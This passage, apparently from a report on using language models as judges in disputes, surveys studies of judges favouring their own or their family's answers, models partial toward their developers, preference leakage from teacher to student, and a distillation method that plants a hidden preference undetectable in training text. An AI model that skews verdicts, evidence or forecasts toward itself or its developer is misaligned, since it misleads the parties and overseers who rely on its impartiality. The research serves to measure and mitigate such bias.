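| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.076 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | 0.076 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.084 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.034 |

The Llama row is slightly off because of rounding. Qwen and Yi favoured their own families by the same amount. Across all four families, the average lift was 6.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 8.4 points.

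Keeping the answer fixed removes differences in quality that all the judges can see, but a judge may still notice a real merit in its family's answers that the others miss. To check this, Awuni and colleagues had three NLP researchers compare 400 pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them. They excluded one researcher under criteria fixed in advance, and the other two agreed on 266 pairs. In a regression on the pairs that could be matched to the judges' verdicts, the coefficient for sharing a family was 0.370 without the human labels and 0.382 with them. If the judges had been picking up quality that people also recognise, the coefficient should have fallen. However, the two researchers agreed only moderately, so they could have missed smaller differences in quality.

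The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Awuni and colleagues ran the analysis in 72 ways, varying choices such as how to treat ties and where the prompts came from, and got lifts from 0.039 to 0.231. Removing the Qwen judge lowered the main figure to 0.037.

The order of the answers also had a large influence. Swapping them changed the winner in 55.4% of cases, which is more than ordinary inconsistency can explain. If a judge picks the answer it prefers with probability $p$ each time, its two verdicts will differ with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is never more than half. A higher rate means that the answers' position is affecting the judge's choice. The Gemma judge switched on 78.8% of pairs, about the rate expected of a judge that picks the first answer 88% of the time. These pairs count as ties in the main figure, so they hide any family preference the judge might have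 shown.

Awuni and colleagues also looked at whether the choice of judges changes who wins. In 18.5% of comparisons, a panel in which one judge shared a family with one candidate gave a different outcome from a balanced panel of all four families. Favouritism probably accounts for only part of that, because any change in a panel's membership will change some close results. Dropping one family from the balanced panel changed between 2.2% and 13.4% of outcomes.

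### Judges ranking their own answers

The medical experiment by Ansari and colleagues, in which eight models ranked all eight answers to each question, makes the same kind of comparison for a judge's own work. For each answer, the measure is

$$\text{rank bias} = \bar{r}_{\text{others}} - r_{\text{own}}$$

where $r_{\text{own}}$ is the rank the answer gets from the model that wrote it and $\bar{r}_{\text{others}}$ is its average rank from the other seven judges. Rank 1 is best, so a positive result means that the model placed its answer higher than the others did.

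On average, the judges ranked their own answers 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did, which is about 17% of the seven places an answer can move in a list of eight. The difference varied widely between judges. It was 0.32 positions for Qwen 3.8 27B and 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol ranked its own answers above 89.5% of their competitors, an average rank of about 1.7, while the other judges ranked the same answers at about 4.7. A developer that used Sol as its only judge would have seen Sol near the top of the ranking rather than in the middle.

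Scores and ranks can give opposite impressions of whether a judge favours its own work. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than the other judges did, but ranked them 2.22 places higher. A strict judge can give its own work a low score and everyone else's a lower one, so anyone who checks only the scores could conclude that Terra underrates its own answers.

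Hiding the models' names, the obvious safeguard, did not reduce the judges' bias towards their own answers. On 200 of the questions, Ansari and colleagues compared blind rankings with rankings in which every answer carried its model's name. Judges favoured their own answers by 1.24 positions without names and 1.15 with them. Removing the scoring criteria also made little difference. On a sample of 100 questions, judges asked only to rank the answers on overall quality favoured their own by 1.26 positions.

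The full set of 13,760 judgments includes a second task, in which the models played doctors talking to a simulated patient. Self-preference was about half as large there, between 0.53 and 0.62 positions depending on how much of the conversation the judges saw. No physician review has been completed, so some of these judges may have been right about their own answers and the other seven wrong, though this seems unlikely to explain Sol's self-preference of three places.

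### Evidence against self-preference

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) got a very different result by taking writing out of the experiment. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 story elements from a pool of 200 ready-made sentences about events, characters, settings and style. Their tastes were distinct enough that a simple classifier identified which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance. The same ten models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 without being told which model had made each one.

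Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher marks on average. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. Chae and colleagues therefore fitted a statistical model to estimate how many points judges added to their own work, after accounting for each judge's severity and the quality of each selector's work. The estimate across all ten judges was 0.181 points, which is small but statistically significant.

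Two judges, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, gave at least 81% of their marks as one of two neighbouring scores. When Chae and colleagues excluded them, the estimate fell to 0.003 points. The exclusion is defensible because a judge that gives almost everything the same mark will appear to favour its own selections whenever the other judges consider them poor.

Chae and colleagues also ran a version with all ten judges that let the amount of self-preference vary between judges. The average effect was again not significant, but the differences between judges were large. Some judges may therefore favour themselves while others mark themselves down, even if the average is near zero. This makes the average weak evidence against an objection to one particular judge.

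A second criticism is that what looks like self-preference may be guessing. A judge that got a maths problem wrong may also be unable to identify the correct solution when comparing it with its own. If it votes for its own answer, it might have done the same for anyone's wrong answer.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by swapping in a wrong answer from another model. They took questions on which the judge's answer was worse than a reference answer, found other models that had also done worse on the same question, and measured

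$$\Delta = p_{\text{own}} - p_{\text{other}}$$

Here $p_{\text{own}}$ is the probability that the judge votes for its own answer over the reference answer, and $p_{\text{other}}$ is the probability that it votes for the other model's answer over the same reference. Self-preference is the difference between the two probabilities.

Across 37,448 comparisons reproducing four earlier studies with 16 models, guessing accounted for an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. In 44% of the experiments, no bias remained or the judge judged its own work slightly more harshly than that of others. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, Llama 3.1 8B chose its own wrong answers 35.5% of the time, but it chose other models' wrong answers only 0.3 percentage points less often.

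The bias that remained was concentrated in larger models. Among Qwen 2.5 judges on MMLU, it rose steadily with size, from 2.8 points at 3 billion parameters to 19.3 at 72 billion. For Llama 3.3 70B it was 23.3 points. The estimates for large models rest on only about 50 questions each, because strong models make few mistakes, but they are too large to dismiss.

The 90% figure is a share of the votes that judges cast for their own inferior answers, and a judge choosing at random would cast such votes half the time. Ansari and colleagues had already subtracted the other judges' view of each answer when they calculated the 1.22 positions in the medical experiment, so the 90% figure does not imply that this result should shrink to 0.12.

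### When a judge is right to prefer itself

When questions have known correct answers, researchers can sort a judge's votes for itself into justified and harmful ones. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) does this for mathematics, factual knowledge and programming. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models. The useful cases are those in which exactly one answer was correct.

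The strong models' preference for their own answers was mostly justified. On the maths problems, when the 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 chose its own answer in such a case, it was right 96.6% of the time. Models that were good at solving problems were also good at judging solutions. This favours using the strongest available model as judge, even if it is also a candidate.

When the same model's own maths answer was wrong and the other answer was right, it still preferred its own 86% of the time. On factual questions, it did so 73% of the time. Better models tended to prefer their own answers at higher rates when they were wrong, although they made fewer mistakes.

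A developer reading a leaderboard might accept that trade-off, since the errors are rare and the overall ranking will be roughly right. It looks worse to someone whose correct answer the judge rejected. Arbitration rules exist mainly for people in that position, who aren't helped by the judge's accuracy on other answers.

*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict the finding about size. The researchers measured self-preference as the gap between how often a judge picks its own answers and how often a panel of three outside models picks them. Larger models had smaller gaps. Against answers from Llama 3.1 70B, the gap was 41.7 points for the smallest Qwen 2.5 model and 2.1 points for the 14-billion-parameter version.

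Small models' apparent bias toward their own answers seems to come mostly from guessing. A tiny model will lose nearly every comparison with a 70-billion-parameter one, so if it votes more or less at random, it will choose its own answer about half the time and appear heavily biased. When Roytburg and colleagues applied their test to the responses and preference data from the same study, the smallest Qwen model's self-preference was −0.2 points. The larger Qwen models still showed a self-preference of 9 to 12 points, which is easier to overlook because large models are usually right.

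### Which disagreements are real

The main experiments differ in what the judges saw and in what the researchers compared their verdicts with. Each design leaves a different gap.

| Experiment | What the judge assessed | What its verdict was compared with | What could still mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awuni and colleagues | Pairs of written answers, none its own | Other families' verdicts on the same answers | Judges may value different things for good reasons |
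| Ansari and colleagues | Eight medical answers, one its own | The other seven judges' ranking of the same answer | The other seven may be wrong |
| Chae and colleagues | Selections of ready-made sentences | The score expected from that judge and that selector | No judge saw a model's own prose |
| Roytburg and colleagues | Its own inferior answer against a better one | Its verdict on another model's inferior answer | Strong models supply few examples |
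| Chen, Wei and colleagues | Its own answer against another, one of them correct | The correct answer | Guesses count as self-preference |

Guessing can also affect the first two experiments, mainly where the candidate is weak. A judge ranking eight answers at random would place its own at 4.5 on average. The other judges placed Qwen 3.8 27B's medical answers at about 7.0, so random ranking by Qwen would look like a bias of 2.5 places. The 0.32 places it showed could easily come from inaccurate judging. Guessing does not explain GPT-5.6 Sol's result. The other judges placed its answers near the middle, at 4.7, so random ranking would have moved them by only 0.2 places, whereas the observed shift was three.

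The four-family experiment gives similarly mixed results, with good evidence of real favouritism for Qwen, Llama and Gemma but weaker evidence for Yi. Guessing moves support towards 0.5, and the Yi judge raised Yi's support from 0.421 to 0.497, about what guessing would produce. Qwen and Llama already had support above 0.5 from the other judges, and their own judges raised it further. Gemma's own judge raised its support from below 0.5 to above.

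The story-element and medical experiments conflict less than their headline results suggest. In the medical experiment, Ansari and colleagues' judges read complete answers, including the models' habits of phrasing and layout. In the story-element experiment, Chae and colleagues deliberately removed those habits. Both results would make sense if judges favour their own writing style but not their own choice of content. Putting the medical answers into one common style and having the same judges rank them again would test this with fairly little work.

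Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges made fewer harmful choices when they reasoned at length before giving a verdict. But Roytburg and colleagues got inconsistent results when they repeated this with their stricter comparison, and some Qwen judges became more biased.

### Familiarity, recognition and labels

One of two current explanations for self-preference is that judges recognise their own text. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) proposed this in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. In experiments on news summaries, the models that were better at telling their own summaries from others' also favoured their own more.

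The alternative explanation is that judges favour text that is familiar to them. A language model assigns a probability to each successive piece of a text, and its own writing consists of pieces to which it assigns a high probability. If judges rate such text more highly, they will favour their own work even without identifying its author.

Awuni and colleagues tested the role of familiarity by measuring the probability each judge assigned to the first 400 characters of every answer. Judges assigned text from their own family about twice the probability, per token, that they assigned text from other families. Adding this measure to the regression reduced the coefficient for sharing a family from 0.299 to 0.116, a drop of 61%. The researchers don't claim that familiarity causes 61% of the bias, because something else could both make an answer more predictable to a judge and lead the judge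 to prefer it. Establishing the cause would require varying how predictable a text is while keeping its quality the same. Sharing a family still had a significant effect after the adjustment, so familiarity measured this way doesn't account for all of the bias.

The evidence for recognition has weakened since 2024. Roytburg and colleagues returned to the two collections of news articles used in the original work and compared how GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 judged their own inferior summaries with how they judged other models' inferior summaries. Both judges were 18 to 23 points less likely to choose their own. However, GPT-5 labelled which summaries were inferior, so this result also depends on a model's judgment.

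Chae and colleagues conclude, by contrast, that familiarity does not explain self-preference. Each model in their experiment had consistent tastes, so its own selections should have been the most familiar to it, yet it didn't favour them. But the models were selecting from ready-made sentences that none of them had written. If judges respond to predictable wording, the experiment removed what they respond to, and the familiarity explanation would predict the same result.

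Rewriting also reduces the bias. When Chen, Wang and colleagues had another model rewrite all the answers in the same lively style, Llama 3.1 8B's self-preference fell from 18.7 points to 7.2. This result fits both explanations, since rewriting removes familiar phrasing as well as any clue to who wrote the text.

Judges do respond to authorship when told about it. In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues paired selections to which a judge had given nearly equal blind scores, one its own and one from another model. They then presented each selection twice, once as "your own selection" and once as the work of "another language model", so half the labels were false. The "own" label raised scores by 0.43 points on the seven-point scale, whether or not it was true. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label than under the other. Six both raised the scores of work labelled as their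 own and lowered the scores of work labelled as another's, while GPT-5.5 only lowered the scores of work labelled as another's.

The effect carried over to research proposals. The label raised scores for novelty and for the proposal overall, but slightly lowered scores for feasibility. It isn't clear why.

These results seem to conflict with the medical experiment, where revealing who wrote each text slightly reduced self-preference. The difference is probably due to what the judges were told. Ansari and colleagues showed them model names, and a model given a list containing "GPT-5.6 Sol" may not know that this is its own name. A judge might also rate a well-known competitor more highly because of its reputation. Chae and colleagues gave no names and told the judge that the work was its own. Deployers should therefore keep such statements out of the prompt, which is easy enough in a leaderboard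 but harder in systems where a model reviews its own draft. This won't remove the bias that judges show towards their own text when it is unlabelled.

### Rubrics, captions and work by people

Detailed criteria do not always stop model judges from favouring their own work. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested judges that had to decide whether an answer met each item on a list. On HealthBench, which pairs health conversations with such lists, Gemma judges tended to overrate other Gemma models, and the smallest overrated itself by nearly 11 points. Llama judges showed no strong preference for themselves or other Llama models. Bias was comparatively low on items about following instructions, which a judge can check against the text, so specific criteria may help more than a general request to assess quality.

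The tendency also appears when models judge image captions. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write captions for 4,500 images and score their own and one another's captions, which produced 1.29 million scores. After they adjusted for how strict each judge was and how good each captioner was, all twelve models still favoured their own captions. Some models in the same family also favoured one another's. Because the adjustment puts every captioner's scores on a common scale, the results show how unusual a judge's scores for its own captions were, but not how many points the preference added.

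In all of these experiments the competitors were other models, but in disputes and job applications they may be people. For *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) collected 2,245 résumés that people had written before generative AI was common. Several language models wrote their own versions and then acted as recruiters. After controlling for the quality of the content, Xu and colleagues estimated the bias against the human versions at 67% to 82% for the major models. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the recruiter were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own résumés. The gap was widest in business jobs such as sales and accounting.

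It isn't clear that the résumé result shows self-preference. When recruiting models chose between their own version of a résumé and another model's, DeepSeek-V3 preferred its own by 69% against Llama 3.3 70B and by 28% against GPT-4o, but GPT-4o and Llama had no consistent preference for their own. GPT-4o had shown one of the strongest biases against human writing, so it may simply favour the polish that most language models give to a document.

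Which explanation is right affects what a rule about ties between judge and party could achieve. If a judge favours only its own prose, a party can object that the other side used the same model to write its case. But if it favours machine-written prose in general, a party that wrote its own submissions may still be at a disadvantage before a judge from another developer.

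## How developers and training data influence a judge's verdicts

A developer has far more influence over a model judge than a law firm has over a partner who sits as an arbitrator. The developer chooses the text the model learns from, the examples and ratings used in post-training, the written principles the model should follow, the system instructions (standing text that the model receives before each request) and when a new version replaces the old one. Any of these choices can shift verdicts in disputes that nobody at the company knows about. Researchers have tested the effects of some of these choices experimentally, but the effects of others are only plausible guesses.

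### The five routes

In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a very large collection. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether biases acquired at this stage persist through later training. The paper studied reward models, which score answers during the training of other models and which developers usually make by adapting an existing language model. Among one-word answers to the question of what is the greatest thing ever, a reward model based on Google's Gemma scored variations of "Love" highest, while one based on Meta's Llama favored "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

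Across ten leading reward models, those based on Meta's Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher, while those based on Google's Gemma ranked words about relationships higher. The underlying Llama and Gemma models already differed in this way before any post-training. The difference persisted when Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on identical data. A developer that adapts someone else's model therefore inherits some of its preferences. This isn't favouritism towards Google or Meta, since neither company gains from a model that ranks words like "love" or "freedom" higher.

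Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, found that models favour Western companies and penalise defence and pharmaceutical companies. Post-training on instructions reduced such biases, while larger models showed more of them. A drug company would have reason to worry about a judge with these biases even if the company had no connection with the model's developer.

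The best evidence on post-training data concerns preference leakage, in which candidates learn from a judge's own answers. There is less evidence on how the people who write and rate examples affect how a model assesses its developer. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, suggest that a company might train its models on internal documents in which employees speak well of it, but they did not test this.

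A developer's written principles might also influence a judge's verdicts, but their effect has not been tested. Anthropic trains Claude on a document it calls a constitution, which discusses the company's mission and notes Claude's importance to its commercial success. Anthropic also asks Claude there not to privilege the company's interests when helping users. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, focuses more on whose instructions take priority, and it rules out treating the company's revenue as a goal in itself. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein et al., 2026) suggests that this contrast might help explain why Claude models favour their developer more than GPT models do. However, the paper compares only finished products, which differ in many other ways. Testing the explanation would require training two copies of one model on different documents.

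System instructions are much easier to test, because a researcher can change one line without changing the model. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) asked models to match positive and negative words with the names of two AI models. On the public ChatGPT website, GPT-4o strongly associated its own name with the positive words. The preference disappeared when the researchers used OpenAI's programming interface, apparently because no instruction there told the model what it was. The preference returned when they added a line identifying the model as ChatGPT, and reversed when they added a false line identifying it as a competitor.

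The effect extended to the companies. When GPT-4o was correctly told that it was ChatGPT, 97.9% of its answers favoured OpenAI over Google. When it was told that it was Gemini Flash, 10.0% did. The assigned identity also affected how GPT-4o rated the safety of a medical chatbot on a seven-point scale. As "ChatGPT", it rated a GPT-based chatbot at 4.77 and a Gemini-based one at 4.61. As "Gemini Flash", it rated them at 4.57 and 5.12. Adding an instruction to be neutral and unbiased made almost no difference. Lehr and colleagues ran these tests on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are now old, so current models may react less strongly. Still, when a deployer uses a judge through a consumer website, the developer may have given it instructions that the deployer has never seen.

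The fifth route, a version update, can change a judge's verdicts even if the deployer changes nothing. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three open models score the same machine-learning research proposals. If the top 30% of proposals were selected, the update would have changed 37% of the selection for Qwen, 39% for Gemma and 59% for Mistral. Qwen became more lenient and Gemma, if anything, became stricter, while the new Mistral gave identical scores to 93% of the proposals. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, also found that updates changed judges' severity, but updates from the same developer did not consistently make judges stricter or more lenient.

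Updates therefore seem more likely to make a judge unpredictable than loyal. Using the same version throughout helps, but some unpredictability remains. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) compared two versions of Claude Sonnet and found that repeated runs changed 5.2% of individual verdicts for one version and 14.7% for the other.

### How models discuss their developers' controversies

Finke and Casper tested the combined effect of a developer's choices on finished models. They had 21 models from seven companies discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies and registered their hypotheses before collecting answers.

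Most of the stories came from the New York Times and popular links on Hacker News, a technology forum, between April 2024 and April 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the stories for relevance, reputational risk and controversy. Finke and Casper removed duplicates and kept up to 50 stories per company. They then added 17 that journalism and policy experts suggested and 15 about DeepSeek and Alibaba, which had received little coverage. They could not obtain the full text of 19 stories, which left 206.

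The researchers adjusted statistically for differences in how serious the stories were, by comparing how different companies' models discussed the same story. They did not pair each story with an equally serious one about another company, which would have been difficult because some companies' controversies are worse than others'. Among the candidate stories, those about xAI had an average reputational risk of 6.0 out of 10, compared with 2.9 for those about Anthropic.

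The models answered 25 kinds of request, such as to summarise a story, assess its author's fairness or advise on a boycott of the company. Model judges from the same seven companies then scored the answers from 1 to 5 on language, content and completeness, with higher scores for answers more favourable to the company in the story. The average of the three scores, $Y$, is modelled as

$$Y = \mu + \alpha_i + \beta_j + \gamma_k + \nu_t + \theta_c\chi + \epsilon$$

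Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_i$ is how favourable model $i$ is in general, and $\beta_j$ is how favourably models discuss story $j$. The next two terms adjust for the judge and the type of request, and $\epsilon$ is the remaining error. $\chi$ is ½ if the story is about the model's own developer, $c$, and −½ otherwise. $\theta_c$ is the developer's partiality.

Suppose xAI's models give scores 0.3 points higher than other models do on stories about other companies, and 0.8 points higher on stories about xAI. The 0.3 points reflect general generosity, so the partiality is roughly the remaining 0.5. Finke and Casper express partiality as a share of the largest possible gap, so a value of 1 would mean that a model was entirely favourable to its own developer and entirely unfavourable to everyone else.

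| Developer | Partiality | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | +0.148 | +0.135 to +0.161 |
| DeepSeek | +0.082 | +0.065 to +0.099 |
| Anthropic | +0.047 | +0.031 to +0.064 |
| OpenAI | +0.036 | +0.023 to +0.048 |
| Alibaba | +0.004 | −0.015 to +0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to +0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to +0.002 |

The researchers checked whether chance could explain these figures by shuffling the model's unexplained errors a million times and re-estimating partiality each time. The results for the first four developers were far outside the range that chance would produce. xAI's partiality amounts to about 0.6 points on the five-point scale, and OpenAI's to about 0.14.

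Grok 4.20, from xAI, was the most partial model, at +0.183. All twelve models from the first four developers had intervals entirely above zero. The other nine ranged from +0.017 for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, whose interval included zero, down to −0.026 for the older Llama 3 70B. The newest models from the four partial developers tended to be less partial than their predecessors. That may be real progress, but newer models may also be better at detecting tests.

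Some of the partiality may come from disbelief. A keyword search found signs of doubt that the story was real in about 22% of Claude models' answers about Anthropic stories, compared with 9% of their answers about other companies. Some stories were too recent for the models to know about, but adjusting for this only reduced Anthropic's partiality from 0.047 to 0.045. A judge with this habit could do a good deal of damage in a dispute just by finding evidence against its developer harder to believe.

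Finke and Casper also tested whether judges scored answers differently when a story was about the judge's own developer, and found no such effect for any of the seven companies. This is good evidence that the judges did not distort the main result, but weaker evidence of how they would decide a case. The judges were rating how favourable an answer was, and it isn't obvious which rating a judge loyal to its developer would give. They also did not know which model had written the answer.

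### When the developer is only mentioned

Betley and colleagues tested whether naming a company changes answers that should not depend on it. In one task, a user who is considering investing in an AI company asks for the probability that the AI bubble will pop within five years. The researchers varied the company and the wording, and collected 21,000 answers from each of six models.

Claude Opus 4.7 gave a probability 6.5 percentage points lower when the user was considering Anthropic than when the user was considering another company. The gap was 2.3 points for Opus 4.6 and 3.2 for Opus 4.8. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 showed no bias towards OpenAI. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed a slight bias against Google, giving a probability 1.2 points higher when the user was considering it.

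A model might reasonably treat the first question as one about the particular investment. That reading is harder to justify in a second task, which showed models a post criticising language models, with a company tagged at the end, and asked how likely it was that any company would reach human-level AI with such models by 2035. Opus 4.7 was 3.2 points more optimistic when the tag named Anthropic, and Gemini was 3.9 points less optimistic when the tag named Google. The GPT models were again neutral.

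The bias can also affect which evidence a model presents. One user was choosing between an interesting job and a better-paid but duller one at another company, and asked for research on how much interesting work matters. Claude Fable 5 cited a paper, on how employees can reshape their jobs, in 50% of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic, but only 15% when the user would be leaving Anthropic. It also described the paper as more supportive of moving when the offer came from Anthropic. A user who saw only one answer could not tell how it would have differed if the companies had been reversed.

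In the task closest to a model judge's work, two coding agents, Claude Code running Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.4, each picked the best of four answers in a spreadsheet. Claude Haiku 4.5 had written all four, but the spreadsheet randomly attributed them to two Anthropic and two OpenAI models. Both agents preferred answers attributed to more capable models. On general questions, each also preferred its own company's model when comparing answers labeled Claude Opus 3 and GPT-4o. On mathematical proofs, Claude Code chose the Opus label 37% of the time and the GPT-4o label 26% of the time, while Codex treated the two equally.

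When the researchers told the agents to load only the questions and answers, the bias disappeared. But hiding the models' names did not reduce self-preference in the medical experiment. The difference makes sense because the medical judges could respond to differences in the text, whereas in the agent experiment the same model had written every answer and only the labels could favour a company.

### Why the two studies disagree

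Both studies found that Claude models favour Anthropic, but their results for OpenAI and Google differ. Different model versions can't fully explain this, because both studies included GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 showed a small but statistically significant partiality (+0.031) in the news experiment and no bias in the forecasts.

The most likely reason is that the questions were different. A negative news story gives a model an opportunity to defend or criticise its developer, whereas the forecasts mention the developer only in passing. A model could be inclined to excuse a company's conduct without being more optimistic about its investments.

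The studies also use different baselines. Finke and Casper measure how a model discusses a story relative to how other companies' models discuss it, so a view that all the models share would cancel out. Betley and colleagues' main comparison is between one model's answers about different companies, so a view of Google that all models shared could look like a bias of Gemini's. That could explain part of Gemini's apparent lean against Google. In the news experiment, which removes shared views, Gemini's partiality was almost exactly zero.

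Betley and colleagues developed most of their tasks by trying them on Claude models first, which they warn may make Claude look worse relative to the others. Tasks developed on GPT models might have shown a bias towards OpenAI instead. Anyone checking a judge before a dispute would do better to test it on questions like those it will decide than to rely on a general finding about its developer.

### Preference leakage

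A judge may also be tied to a candidate through the candidate's training. Developers often train a model on answers from a stronger one because these are cheaper than human writing. If the stronger model later judges the model trained on its answers, it may reward habits that came from those answers. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Preference Leakage*.

They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B answer the same 30,000 prompts. They then trained separate copies of a smaller model on each set of answers, so that each of the three teachers had its own student. The students competed in pairs on two standard tests, with both of their teachers as judges. For students $i$ and $j$, the preference leakage score is

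$$\text{PLS}(i,j) = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{W_{ii}-A_{ij}}{A_{ij}} + \frac{W_{jj}-A_{ji}}{A_{ji}}\right], \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{W_{ii}+W_{ij}}{2}$$

$W_{ij}$ is student $i$'s win rate when teacher $j$ is the judge, and $A_{ij}$ is student $i$'s average win rate across the two judges. For example, if each student wins 60% of the time when its own teacher judges and 40% when the other teacher does, both averages are 50%. Each fraction is then 10/50, so the score is 20%.

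With Mistral 7B as the student model, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. Tests with a larger Qwen model showed the same pattern. Both high scores involve Gemini, which may have favored its own student's style especially strongly. Alternatively, GPT-4o and Llama may have such similar preferences that neither favored its own student much over the other's. The score averages the two judges, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

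Li and colleagues then varied the tie between the judge and the model that wrote the training data, using the GPT-4o and Gemini pair.

| Tie between the judge and the writer of the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had learned from the judge's answers, same prompts | 19.3% |
| The writer had learned from the judge's answers, different prompts | 22.3% |
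| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The second and third rows are the most troubling for anyone drafting disclosure rules. The student in those tests was not trained on the judge's answers, only on those of another model that had learned from the judge, yet the leakage was nearly as large as with direct training. A developer could truthfully say that it had not trained its candidate on the judge's answers, and the judge could still favour that candidate.

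The training method mattered even more than the tie. The score was 23.6% when the student learned to imitate complete answers, 5.2% when it learned from its teacher's choices between pairs of answers, and −2.7% when it was given four examples in its prompt and no training. Apparently a student picks up far more of the judge's preferences by copying its writing than by learning from its choices. But all these comparisons used one small student model and one pair of teachers.

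A newer study found no clear leakage. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to coach dental hygiene students, using scenarios and feedback written by Claude Sonnet 5. If a Claude judge favoured such models, its scores should have risen relative to a GPT judge's as the amount of Claude-written training data increased. Its relative scores for correctness rose for one model and fell for the other, and no measure showed the predicted change in both. However, even the smallest training set contained about 1,000 Claude-written examples, so the comparison would miss the leakage if most of it occurs within the first thousand.

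Preference leakage is hard to detect from a candidate's answers. When Li and colleagues asked the judges to identify their own students' work, their accuracy was between 30% and 53%, no better than guessing. A small classifier that the researchers trained for the task identified the right student 82.4% of the time, against 33% by chance, so the text did contain traces of its origin. But the researchers knew which three teachers were possible and had plenty of examples from each student, and an outsider checking a suspicious leaderboard would usually have neither advantage.

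A high score from a related judge does not prove leakage, because a model trained on a strong model's outputs may have written a good answer. When Li and colleagues mixed training data from the judge with other data, leakage rose with the share of judge data, and they found no clear threshold below which leakage was absent.

### Whether intent matters

None of these results shows that a developer instructed its model to favour that developer. Finke and Casper consider three explanations for partiality: the developer wanted it, it was a side effect of something else, or the model developed a tendency to protect its developer without anyone planning it. They can't determine from their experiment which explanation is right. They cite one case of a deliberate instruction. xAI's head of engineering acknowledged a change to Grok's system instructions that blocked sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald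 Trump of spreading misinformation. But a change to one model's instructions doesn't explain the results for four companies.

Intent should matter little in deciding whether to remove a judge. The test of justifiable doubts depends on how likely an improper influence looks, not on whether anyone planned it, and the award in *Commonwealth Coatings* was set aside even though no one alleged actual bias. A party in a dispute with xAI would have the same reason to object to Grok whether its partiality came from an executive's order or from an unintended effect of training.

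Intent could still affect what the informed person expects. A developer that deliberately biased its model on one subject might have done so on others and tried to hide it. An accidental bias may disappear in the next version, and the developer has less reason to resist correcting it. In *Halliburton*, the UK Supreme Court took account of the arbitrator's openness after the problem was discovered, so a developer's response to evidence of bias might reasonably count too.

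The small size of the effect is a harder problem for the appearance test. The evidence that OpenAI's models are partial is very strong, but the average effect is about a seventh of a point on a five-point scale, which might change the result only in a very close case. Read literally, the IBA's test requires only that the arbitrator is likely to be influenced, not that the influence is likely to change the result, so a small but reliable bias could be enough. But a court might well hesitate to go that far based on how a model discusses news stories.

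### What output tests miss

Output tests can measure a judge's bias only on the questions that testers thought to ask. They usually can't identify the cause, because a written principle, employees' documents and a hidden system instruction could all produce the same results. The remedy depends on the cause, since a deployer may be able to remove an instruction but only the developer can retrain the model.

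They also can't show whether a particular verdict was biased. Betley and colleagues could detect bias only by comparing many answers, and the models' own explanations were of limited help. In the job-offer task, most models mentioned a possible bias in fewer than 1% of answers. Claude Fable 5 mentioned a conflict of interest in about 55% of answers when the offer came from Anthropic, but an answer can mention a conflict without saying that the conflict affected it.

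A candidate's ancestry is even harder to establish. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) points out that student models can retain traces of their teachers, so two models may agree because they share an origin. Using separate judges for training and testing addresses only part of this problem. *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026) calls such a set-up "leakage-free" but acknowledges that the label does not cover pretraining data. Even developers may not know a model's full ancestry. Finke and Casper cite an estimate that at least 30% of new web pages in Google's search results contain substantial amounts of AI-written text, any of which could end up in a later model's pretraining data.

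Even an auditor who reads all the training text may miss some of a model's preferences. In *Distill to Detect* (2026), researchers gave a small Llama model a hidden preference for the soft drink Fanta. They instructed a teacher model to prefer Fanta, then trained the Llama model to match the teacher's probabilities for each next word in text on unrelated subjects. The Llama model acquired the preference even though that text contained no biased content. The researchers chose a stage of training at which the preference had grown but had not begun to affect other answers. To uncover such a preference from training records, an auditor would need to know which model was the teacher and what instructions it had received.

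## Whether a panel of different models removes the bias

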